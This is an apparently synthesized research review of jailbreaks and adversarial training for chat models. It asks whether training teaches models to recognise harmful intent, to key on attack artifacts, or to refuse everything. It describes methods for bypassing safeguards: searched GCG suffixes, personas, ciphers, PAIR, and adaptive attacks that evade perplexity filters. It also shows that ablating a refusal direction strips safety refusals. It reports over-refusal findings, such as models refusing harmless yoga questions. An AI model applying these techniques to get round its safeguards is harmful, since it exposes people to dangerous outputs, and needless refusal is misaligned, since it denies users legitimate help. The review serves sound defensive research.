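# Harm Recognition and Attack-Artifact Shortcuts in Adversarially Trained Language Models

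## Jailbreaks, refusals and what can be measured inside a model

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. A jailbreak rewrites or wraps a harmful request to make a safety-trained model comply. One defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model further on inputs, or on disturbances of its internal state, chosen to make the current model fail. If the model then refuses attacks that used to work, we can't tell from the refusals alone what it has learned.

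Suppose, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous request, that a developer has trained a model to refuse recipes for lemon cake. A user can ask for the recipe in one plain sentence. The user can also add to that sentence twenty tokens (the words and word fragments in which a model reads text) of jumbled syllables, brackets and punctuation that a search program picked. Another option is to ask the model to play a pastry chef who has no rules and never turns a customer away, and then ask the chef for the recipe. The user can also swap every letter of the request for another by a fixed rule, and tell the model to decode the message and answer in the same code.

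All four versions ask for lemon cake. A request's intent is what it asks for, regardless of its wording, format or language, and in the real case that intent is harmful. The jumble, the chef and the scrambled letters are attack artifacts, which are surface traces that an attack method leaves behind and that do not themselves make a request harmful. Suppose the developer trains the model on the jumbled version until it refuses. The model may have learned to react to the request for cake under any disguise. This would be invariant harm recognition, an internal signal of harmful intent that stays the same when only the disguise changes. Or it may have learned to react to the jumble, which would be a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data because of a correlation and fails when the correlation breaks.

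### Where the disguises come from

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers on attacks and defences, traces the main attack families (jailbreaks grouped by method) to abilities that models acquire in ordinary training. A language model first learns to continue text. If a prompt ends in words that look like the start of a helpful answer, the model is likely to continue with the rest of it, and many suffix attacks exploit this. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions, including instructions to play a role or answer in an unusual format. Lin and colleagues suggest that a prompt that makes many such demands leaves the model more likely to overlook the purpose of the request.

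Attacks written in ciphers or rarely used languages work because a large model learns to read such text from its general training data, while its safety training contains little of it. Some of these attacks work only on capable models, since a weak model cannot decode the message. Progress in fixing this has been slow. In one attempt described in the survey, fine-tuning on translated safety data cut the rate of unsafe answers in a multilingual test from 0.8 to 0.6, but the model's usefulness score also fell from 0.45 to 0.35.

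Unlike the rest, searched suffixes are written by a program. The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It starts from a row of placeholder tokens, uses the model's gradients to propose replacements, and keeps the ones that make a compliant answer more likely.

### Perplexity, a number for the jumble

A language model assigns every token a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text x of t tokens,

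PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) ),

which equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Take an invented prompt whose tokens have a geometric-mean probability of 0.2. Its perplexity is 1/0.2 = 5. A jumble whose tokens sit at 0.001 has a perplexity of 1,000. In a prompt made half of each, the logarithms average out, and the result is √(5 × 1,000), or about 71. If the jumble makes up only a tenth of the tokens, the whole prompt scores about 8.5, and a long polite preamble has nearly hidden it.

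Suffixes found by search tend to have high perplexity because the basic GCG objective does not reward readable text, and most strings of tokens are unreadable. Persona prompts are written by people in ordinary prose, and rewording a request in the past tense ("How did people use to bake lemon cake?") changes a few words and leaves a normal sentence. Neither contains much text that a scoring model would rate as improbable.

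In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small, older OpenAI model. Excluding prompts that still carried the placeholder suffix, every prompt scored above 200, and nearly 90% of the examples scored above 1,000. A set of 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4 scored about as low as everyday text. They then trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length. On test data, it caught 355 of the 359 genuine suffix attacks and none of the 23 human-written ones. The classifier was deliberately built to detect an artifact, and it missed attacks that had the same aims but lacked that artifact. They did not test ciphers.

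Perplexity responds far more to a text's form than to its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the first score to 1,045. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it, so values from different models are not comparable.

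Ordinary prompts can have high perplexity too. Alon and Kamfonas found some that scored ten times higher than the attacks, often very short prompts or ones with code, mathematics or foreign words. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, built a filter that blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds the highest in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Across five models of six to seven billion parameters, it stopped nearly every GCG prompt but also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions. A variant that scores ten tokens at a time, so that a preamble cannot dilute an attack's score, flagged about 9%.

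Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, meaning a new attack generated against the defence being tested. When they added low perplexity to the goals of the search, the suffixes became more readable but stopped working. That result has not held up. The adaptive attack in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) brought the perplexity of attacked prompts well below that of natural ones. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) build on the fact that fluent optimised suffixes can match ordinary text on whole-prompt perplexity. Garbled text is therefore a product of one way of searching, found in the early GCG suffixes that many experiments use, and attackers can avoid it.

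### Activations, directions and probes

A refusal of the cake and a refusal of the jumble look alike in a model's output. Anyone with the model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while producing its answer.

For each token, the model carries a list of numbers from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list, and the running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in the list, typically thousands.

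Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5), and two harmless ones produce (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives r = (3, 4). Researchers in this field usually use "direction" to mean a difference of two mean activations like this one. Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

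Now a new request arrives with activation x = (4, 3).

- Its *projection* on the direction is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. The harmful mean projects to 7 and the harmless mean to 2, so the new request lies about halfway between them.
- Its *cosine similarity* with the direction is the projection divided by the length of x, here 4.8/5 = 0.96. The cosine ignores size and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for vectors at right angles. Researchers also use it to compare two directions with each other.
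- *Directional ablation* removes the component along the direction while the model runs: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂. Here that gives (4, 3) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84), whose projection is zero.

Ablation moves the harmful and harmless means to the same point, (0.8, −0.6). Adding r to the harmless mean, (2, 1), gives the harmful mean, (5, 5).

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. In the example, it could be a rule that labels a request harmful if its projection exceeds 4.5, the halfway mark. That rule classifies all four original requests correctly and puts the new one barely on the harmful side.

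Probes and interventions support different conclusions, which are easy to confuse. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information correlated with the label, but later layers may not use that information. Ablating or adding a direction changes the activations, and the resulting change in behavior is evidence about what the model uses. However, the intervention may also disturb other information represented partly along the same direction.

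### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied these tools to 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Most later work on refusal inside models starts from its result.

The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. At every layer, and at each of the fixed formatting tokens that follow the user's request, they took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. Each difference was a candidate direction. They then used 32 further instructions of each kind to pick the candidate that best switched refusal off when ablated and on when added, while changing little else. The selected direction had both effects in all 13 models. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions began to answer them when the direction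 was ablated. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The team then made the ablation permanent by editing the weights. The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, up from 7.0% when the unedited model was asked directly. Scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, dropped consistently. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 22.6% of the time under its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 79.9% of the time without it.

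One experiment ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B alone, with a suffix known to jailbreak the model, and with a random suffix of the same length. Activations on the instructions alone had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction, and the similarity stayed high with the random suffix. The working suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. It also shifted the attention of the heads that contribute most to the refusal direction from the request to the suffix. (Attention heads are components that move information between tokens.) Since the random suffix had no such effect, adding irrelevant text does not by itself explain the loss of refusal. The researchers note that they tested only one suffix on one small model.

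Arditi and colleagues derived the "refusal direction" by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. A safety-trained model refuses the harmful ones and answers the others, so the contrast mixes harm with refusal. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for what it does, and concede that it may represent "harm" or "danger". *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) have since extracted a separate harmfulness direction.

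Refusal seems to involve more than a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent instead of taking differences of means. They found cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few basis directions with non-negative weights. Vectors sampled from these cones also controlled refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grew. The researchers also found directions that barely affect each other. Ablating one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations nearly unchanged through all the layers. Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers can mix them.

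Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to requests too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Ablating the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, similarly found that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals and that several different directions can do this, but that even five dimensions do not reliably capture refusal in general contexts. On this evidence, the 2024 result holds as a claim that one well-chosen direction is enough to turn off safety refusals, though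 other directions can also do so.

### Counting failures in both directions

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer when an attack is used. It depends on how researchers decide that an answer is harmful. Lin and colleagues note that some researchers count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while others have a language model judge the reply. The first method counts gibberish as a successful attack. ASRs from papers that use different methods are therefore hard to compare, even when the attack has the same name.

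Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. A model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything or avoid over-refusal by answering everything, so neither measure is enough on its own. Joad and colleagues steered models along each of their 11 directions on a balanced set of 200 harmful and harmless prompts. Strengthening any of the directions increased refusals of both kinds of prompt until both were close to saturation. A fall in ASR after adversarial training could come from the same kind of general shift towards refusal, and readers can't tell whether it does without an over-refusal figure from the same model.

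*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the usual benchmark for over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts that sound alarming, 25 in each of ten types, such as figures of speech, violence in video games and definitions of dangerous things. Another 200 handwritten prompts are unsafe counterparts that differ by a small edit, such as changing killing a Python process to killing a person. These are included to catch models that do well on the safe prompts by answering everything.

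The 2023 results varied widely between models. Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 that set an alarming phrase in a safe context such as a game. Mistral 7B refused almost no safe prompts and complied with even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters, and answered only one unsafe prompt. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals of safe prompts to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words. A model that refuses a safe prompt because it contains "kill" is also relying on a shortcut, as is one that refuses because it detects the jumbled text of an attack.

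XSTest doesn't test whether a model refuses harmless requests that contain attack artifacts, such as a jumbled suffix. Its safe prompts contain frightening words but no attack artifacts, so a model that refused every prompt with a jumbled suffix, whatever the prompt asked for, could still get a perfect score. Detecting this behavior requires a harmless request, such as one for a pancake recipe, with a jumbled suffix attached.

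## Why training on attacks could teach either rule

Adversarial training usually combines attacked harmful requests, which the model should refuse, with ordinary harmless ones, which it should answer. This mixture leaves out harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a pancake request with a jumbled suffix. Since every jumbled prompt in the data is harmful, a model can fit the data by refusing all jumbled prompts, without working out what they ask for.

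### The objective, and R2D2 step by step

Adversarial training puts one optimisation inside another. An attacker searches for the disguise that works best on the current model, and the developer then adjusts the model to resist that disguise. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the problem for language models roughly as follows. Let x be a harmful request, y a harmful answer to it and r a refusal, and let B(x) be the set of disguised versions of x that the attack can produce. The attacker picks

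x* = the member of B(x) that makes log p(y | x*) largest,

and the developer solves

min over θ of −E[ log p(r | x*) + log(1 − p(y | x*)) ] − E[ log p(y′ | x′) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights. The first average runs over harmful requests. The second runs over ordinary instructions x′ with good answers y′, and keeps the model useful.

This formula offers an argument for invariant harm recognition. If the attacker could search every possible disguise, it would find any that a shortcut missed, so only a model that refused the request in all its forms would reach a low loss. Real attackers search much smaller sets. For GCG, B(x) contains only the original request followed by a searched suffix, which is usually gibberish. If a model refuses whenever it sees gibberish, this attacker will find few suffixes that work, and the objective does not constrain how the model handles a persona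 or a cipher.

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2, applies the objective with GCG as the attacker. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced it alongside the test set of that name. GCG needs about 20 minutes to build one prompt against a seven-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre GPU, which is too slow to repeat at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training and improves a few at a time. Each prompt x in the pool has a target string t, the harmful answer that the attack tries to bring about. One round runs as follows:

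1. Draw 8 prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run 5 steps of GCG on each of them against the current model, to make t more probable.
3. Compute two losses on the 8 improved prompts, and a third on ordinary conversations from a dataset called UltraChat.
4. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the three losses.

R2D2 runs for 500 rounds and resets 20% of the pool, or 36 prompts, after every 50 rounds to keep the attacks varied. Mazeika and colleagues applied it to the base version of Mistral 7B in 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Building a new GCG prompt for each of the 4,000 draws would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

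The two losses on attack prompts are

L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x)) and L_toward = −log p(t_refusal | x).

The away loss penalises the model for giving the harmful target a high probability. When p(t | x) is 0.9 the loss is 2.3, and when it is 0.1 the loss is about 0.1. A model could satisfy the away loss by answering with nonsense, so the toward loss trains it to answer with one fixed refusal string. The third loss is the standard loss for training a model to imitate the good answers in UltraChat.

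R2D2 never attaches a searched suffix to a harmless request, so these suffixes appear in training only on prompts that the model must refuse. Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 brought smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested that training may need several diverse attacks.

### Perturbing activations instead of text

Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table with one entry per token. Embedding-space training, also known as continuous adversarial training, leaves the text alone and adds a small vector δ to each embedding. In the form that Fu and Wang study, the attacker chooses the vectors, each no longer than a radius ε, that make the harmful answer most probable. The developer then trains the model to prefer the refusal anyway:

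min over θ of −α · E[ log p(r | e(x) + δ*) − log p(y | e(x) + δ*) ] − E[ log p(y′ | x′) ],

where e(x) is the list of embeddings, δ* is the attacker's choice and α sets the balance between safety and usefulness. Since embeddings vary continuously, ordinary gradient steps find δ*, with no search through tokens. Fu and Wang trained Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, this way in about 16 minutes. Latent adversarial training makes the same kind of change deeper in the model, by adding δ to the residual stream at one or more hidden layers.

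Embedding-space and hidden-layer training both leave the prompt as a plain request for lemon cake, with no odd tokens and the perplexity of an ordinary sentence. But the model could still detect the perturbation. Only harmful prompts are perturbed, and a perturbed embedding matches no entry in the embedding table, so a model could learn to refuse whenever it sees embeddings that fall between tokens. That rule would be useless against real jailbreaks, because typed text always maps to exact table entries. So if embedding-space training lowers the ASR of text attacks, this shortcut can't be the reason. A lower ASR after hidden-layer training is weaker evidence against such a shortcut, since text attacks may produce hidden activations that the perturbations also produced. Both methods leave the request's alarming words unchanged, so a model could still learn a shortcut based on those words.

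In Fu and Wang's results, training greatly reduced ASR but also greatly lowered the models' win rates on ordinary instructions. The success rate of GCG against Vicuna 7B fell from 84.6% to 12.6%. The success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works, fell from 64.4% to 7.8%. PAIR's prompts are readable, so the gain extends well beyond jumbled suffixes. But Vicuna's answers to ordinary instructions beat those of an older OpenAI model only 36.7% of the time, down from 76.9%, and Mistral 7B's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. Win rates don't show whether the models refused more requests of every kind or wrote worse answers, since either would lower them.

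Circuit breaking trains a model without an attacker. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) assume that the internal state behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack that elicits it. They collect harmful answers, and for models that already refuse, they remove the requests that led to them. They then train a copy of the model until its activations on this text are at right angles to the original model's. The loss is max(0, cos(h_original, h_new)), the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, with negative values set to zero. A second loss penalises any change in activations on harmless text, and its weight rises from zero to equal that of the first by the end of training. The data need not contain adversarial suffixes, so the method avoids teaching the model to detect them. However, it acts on the state in which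 a model produces harmful text, which is different from recognising a harmful request. Zou and colleagues also include XSTest in their harmless text, so a good XSTest score is weak evidence about over-refusal in the resulting model.

### Three rules that fit the same data

A drop in ASR after adversarial training could be explained by invariant harm recognition, an artifact shortcut, or blanket refusal, which is a greater readiness to refuse any input.

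A hypothetical training set shows how the data can favor the shortcut. Of its 1,000 prompts, 400 are harmful with a suffix found by search, 100 are harmful with no suffix, and 500 are harmless with no suffix. All the prompts with suffixes have high perplexity, and all the others have low perplexity. A second version adds 400 harmless prompts with suffixes, which the model should answer.

| Rule | Correct on the 1,000 prompts | Correct on all 1,400 |
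|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 50% | 36% |
| Refuse if perplexity is high | 90% | 64% |
| Read intent, seeing through 80% of suffixes | 92% | 94% |
| Refuse if perplexity is high or the prompt is plainly harmful | 100% | 71% |
| Read intent perfectly | 100% | 100% |

On the original 1,000 prompts, the pure perplexity rule misses the 100 plain harmful requests, and the imperfect intent reader misses 80 of the 400 suffixed ones. The combined rule makes no mistakes, even though it never reads intent under a suffix. Perfect intent reading gets the same score, so a developer can't tell from the training score which of the two the model has learned. While the model's grasp of disguised intent is still imperfect, training also rewards it for relying on the jumbled text instead.

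With the added prompts, the intent reader scores higher than the combined rule, because it answers them and the combined rule refuses all 400. The intent reader's 94% assumes that it answers when it can't make out the request. If it refused one in five of the new prompts instead, it would score 89%. Eighty added prompts are enough to bring the two level, because the intent reader starts with 80 more mistakes and the combined rule makes one on each added prompt.

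Real training minimises a graded loss, and a model can combine these rules in any proportion. Researchers therefore need to observe cases where the rules predict different results.

One test uses held-out attacks, meaning attack families that were absent from training. If the model has learned to recognise intent, it should refuse the lemon-cake request from inside the pastry-chef persona, and also in the letter cipher if it can decode the cipher. If it has learned a perplexity shortcut, it should comply with the persona request, which is written in ordinary prose, but still refuse the cipher, because scrambled letters are improbable text. Refusing the cipher is therefore weak evidence of invariance, while refusing the persona request is much better evidence against this shortcut. A low attack success rate on personas cannot rule out blanket refusal, which lowers the success of every attack.

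Adding attack suffixes to harmless prompts can help show which rule a model learned. A model that recognizes harmful intent answers a request about pancakes with or without a suffix, while a model that relies on attack artifacts answers only the plain version. If training made the model refuse more requests in general, it refuses the plain version more often than it did before training. Researchers would also need to test the same suffixed prompts on the model before adversarial training, since a jumbled suffix may confuse a model into declining a request it would otherwise answer.

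Activations should also differ among the three cases. Suppose plain harmful requests project to 7 on a harm direction and plain harmless ones to 2. With invariant recognition, the harmful request stays near 7 under a suffix, a persona or a cipher, and the suffixed pancake request stays near 2. With an artifact shortcut, the two suffixed requests should have similar projections on whatever direction drives refusal, and the request inside the persona should not trigger that direction. Blanket refusal might raise all the projections together, say to 9 and 4, or leave the activations unchanged and lower the threshold at which later layers produce a refusal.

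Ablating the harm direction would be more informative than a probe. It should eliminate most refusals of suffixed requests if those refusals depend on recognising harm, but not if they depend on the suffix.

### Why the simpler rule may come first

The worked example compares fully learned rules, but the order in which a model learns features can also affect which rule it ends up with. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-based training to learn simple predictive features before complex ones. It can lead to gradient starvation, in which a simple feature fits the training data so well that little signal remains for learning a complex one.

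Suppose a model computes its probability of refusing, p, by passing a score through the logistic function. For a prompt that it should refuse, the loss is −log p, and the gradient with respect to the score has size 1 − p. At p = 0.5 the gradient is 0.5. Once the model has learned to refuse prompts that contain jumbled text and p reaches 0.99, the gradient is 0.01, a fiftieth as large, and the training signal for every other feature of those 400 suffixed prompts shrinks by the same factor. The model still learns about intent from the 100 plain harmful requests, but only in plain sentences, so it ends up with the combined rule that scored 100%.

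Starvation should be less complete when the attacker keeps searching, as in R2D2, than with a fixed attack set. When the model's refusals become confident, GCG looks for suffixes that lower that confidence, and the loss rises again. But the new attacks still end in searched tokens, so they push the model to handle more kinds of jumbled suffixes, and not necessarily to read the text before them.

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to ordinary safety training of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It splits a prompt X into C, its semantic intent, and S, its spurious features, which correlate with refusals in the training data but don't make a request harmful. S consists of formatting, meaning the fixed markers and instructions that developers wrap around a user's message, and alarming vocabulary, such as "exploit" in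 a question about computer security.

Their analysis uses a linear stand-in for the model, which predicts the target as θ_C·C + θ_S·S, where C is the prompt's intent and S is its spurious features. They measure the consistency of each part's gradient by its signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average gradient divided by its variance. Intent varies a great deal from prompt to prompt, so its gradient is noisy. The spurious features hardly vary, so training moves θ_S quickly and steadily. In mathematics, the right answers differ, so a nearly constant feature can't fit them, and the remaining error keeps θ_C changing. Refusals are all much alike, so S can fit them almost by itself, and θ_C stops changing once the error vanishes.

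Liu and colleagues call this analysis heuristic, and its assumptions limit what it explains. A feature that hardly varies across the training set can't be used to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a model that relies on it refuses everything. As stated, then, the argument explains blanket refusal at least as well as it explains a shortcut. It applies better to formatting, which surrounds every message, than to a suffix that appears on only some prompts. R2D2 meets one of the argument's conditions, a single fixed refusal string as the target, but its training also includes ordinary conversations with many varied answers.

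Liu and colleagues report a training curve with three phases for reinforcement learning on safety data. In the first 40 steps, the reward rises quickly, while over-refusal and the safety gap between prompts with and without the usual formatting both grow. From step 40 to step 100, the formatting gap narrows, over-refusal keeps growing, and the reward stays close to its maximum. After step 100, the reward is almost flat and the training signal has shrunk sharply. They interpret the phases as a formatting shortcut, then a vocabulary shortcut, then gradient starvation. The order fits simplicity bias, but a general drift towards refusal would also raise both reward and over-refusal.

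Liu and colleagues took 150 harmful prompts and had a language model write a harmless counterpart to each, reusing the words that most affected refusals. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, resisted 98.7% of the harmful prompts but also failed to fully answer 94.7% of the harmless ones. The model still solved 91.8% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 92.8% before safety training, so it had not started to refuse everything. Its refusals seem to depend on words or topics that sound dangerous.

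DeShortcut-Align changes the training to break both correlations. It masks the words or word fragments of a harmful request one at a time and measures how much each changes the probability of the refusal. A language model then writes harmless requests around those words or fragments that change it most. Training pairs these requests with helpful answers, and the 7B reinforcement-learning run used 220 of them alongside 400 harmful prompts. The 400 added prompts in the worked example are the same remedy. For formatting, the method blocks the model's attention to the wrapper and trains the model to still give the same refusal.

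In the 7B model trained with GRPO, average over-refusal on three benchmarks fell from 74.3% to 31.0%. Removing the formatting reduced safety by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 6.5 before, but safety with the formatting in place also fell, from 99.9% to 97.1%. On the 150 pairs, the new model did not fully answer 32.7% of the harmless prompts and resisted 98.0% of the harmful ones. Its training included harmless prompts made by the same rewriting procedure, so the paired test favors it over the baseline.

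Each remedy removed only the correlation it targeted, as one would expect if the model had learned distinct shortcuts. Without the harmless rewrites, over-refusal went back up to 70.0% while the formatting gap stayed small. Without the attention blocking, the formatting gap grew to 12.9 points while over-refusal stayed low.

Liu and colleagues also tested GCG, PAIR and TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores a tree of rewrites. Average resistance rose from 92.7% to 97.7%, which they take as confirmation that the model evaluates harmful intent. The results don't establish this, because the baseline had already resisted 96% of PAIR attacks and 98% of TAP attacks while refusing most of the harmless prompts in the over-refusal benchmarks. A model can therefore resist varied attacks at a high rate while relying on crude rules. The formatting results need similar caution, since part of the dependence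 on formatting existed before this training. Qwen3 4B had already lost 28 points on one safety test when the formatting was removed.

The experiment shows that safety training can produce shortcuts when the data allow them, and that paired harmless prompts weaken those shortcuts. None of these models was trained against searched suffixes, so whether R2D2 has the same problem with suffixes would need to be tested separately.

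### What the suffix-length bound covers

Some theory does address suffixes directly. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that training on suffixes with length on the order of √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M. Training on shorter suffixes is also faster, because longer ones take longer to search for. Training Vicuna 7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token ones.

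The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chat model. It uses in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. A prompt holds N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each yᵢ is a fixed linear function of xᵢ that changes from prompt to prompt, and then a new x whose y the model must predict. The model is a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinearity. The attacker appends M more pairs and shifts each of their x vectors by a distance of at most ε, to make the squared error of the prediction as large as possible. For a model trained on M_train shifted pairs and attacked with M_test, and inputs of dimension d, the error is at most

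O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴).

The last fraction is the fourth power of √M_test / M_train. If the attacker's suffix grows from 30 to 120 tokens, the training suffix has to double for the bound to stay the same. This scaling does not mean that 10 training tokens are enough against 100. When M_train equals √M_test, the last term is still of order N², so the bound stops growing with the attacker's suffix but may still be large.

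The proof also assumes normally distributed inputs, a particular starting point for the weights, unlimited training time, and suffixes whose length is at most on the order of the original prompt's. The distance ε must be on the order of √d. The trained model minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, because minimising the loss itself was too hard.

In this solution, longer training suffixes add a larger term to a matrix that the model inverts, which shrinks its predictions towards zero. With one-dimensional inputs of unit variance, N = 100 and ε = 3, the formula gives predictions that average 98% of the correct value without adversarial training, 79% with M_train = 20 and 50% with M_train = 50. The shrinkage also applies to unattacked prompts. The model becomes robust by responding less to all of its examples, which differs from both intent reading and artifact detection and is closer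 to general caution.

Tests on real models support the length rule for the attack used in training. Fu and colleagues trained five open chat models of seven to eight billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG, the correlation between ASR and √M_test / M_train was above 0.7 in every model. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the ASR of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in all experiments. The correlation was weaker for other suffix search methods. In Llama 3 8B it was 0.26 for one method and zero for another, although the attacks still succeeded no more than half the time.

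The bound applies only to suffix attacks, because training and testing use the same operation and differ only in the number of shifted pairs. Nothing in the regression problem corresponds to a persona or a cipher. Nothing corresponds to harmful intent either, since the model predicts a number and doesn't decide whether to refuse.

Fu and colleagues also tested two attacks without suffixes. Against Vicuna 7B, PAIR succeeded 84% of the time before training, 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, 42% after 20 and 55% after 50. Training gave some protection against PAIR, but longer suffixes did not reliably increase it. The success rate of DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested layers of fiction, fell from 76% to 39% with 5 tokens and to zero with 20. DeepInception's prompts are fluent, so a detector for jumbled text could not have stopped them. Either intent recognition or a greater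 readiness to refuse could have, and the win rates that Fu and colleagues use to measure usefulness don't show which one did.

Fu and Wang extended the theory to embedding-space training. They gave the linear transformer an embedding matrix, perturbed the embeddings during training, and attacked the inputs during testing. Their bound on the error is

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1),

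where ε is the radius of the perturbations in training, ρ the radius of the attack on M of the inputs, and the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how far it stretches vectors in different directions. A larger ε lowers the bound. This is their explanation of why training on perturbed embeddings can protect against attacks made of text.

The formula also suggests avoiding very large or very small singular values, and Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance to the training loss. The penalty raised Vicuna's win rate from 36.7% to 65.1%, but PAIR's success rate also rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. The same penalty lowered Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 45.7% to 29.7%.

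If the embedding matrix stays fixed and ε keeps growing, the first term of the bound and the model's predictions both go to zero, leaving the error of a model that predicts zero for every query. The nearest equivalent among chat models would be one that refuses every request.

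## Tests on attacks the model was not trained on

R2D2 is a good first case for testing on held-out attacks because its developers published what they trained it on, and GCG was the only attack they used.

### R2D2 against fifteen attacks

Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 on HarmBench's 400 text requests, both without an attack and under 15 attacks. A classifier judged whether the model had tried to carry out the harmful task, and it agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. For the 100 requests that ask for copyrighted text, a program checked whether the answer contained that text. They compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, which is also based on Mistral 7B but was tuned for helpfulness, with no safety training.

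Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeds against R2D2 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The Llama 2 chat models were previously the most robust to GCG. In their full results for all 400 requests, the figures are 5.5% and 32.5%.

| Attack | What it does to the request | Zephyr 7B ASR | R2D2 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds a suffix searched against this model | 69.5% | 5.5% |
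| GCG, transferred | Adds a suffix searched against other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Zero-shot | Replaces it with a language model's own prompt | 60.0% | 7.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Inserts it into fixed templates, often personas | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| No attack | Leaves it plain | about 66% | 14.2% |
| AutoDAN | Wraps it in a template evolved by a program | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Stochastic few-shot | Like zero-shot, with feedback from this model | 62.0% | 43.5% |
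| PAP | Rewords it persuasively | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | Rewords it repeatedly, with feedback | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, transferred | Rewords it, with feedback from GPT-4 | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| TAP | Explores a tree of rewordings, with feedback | 66.5% | 60.8% |

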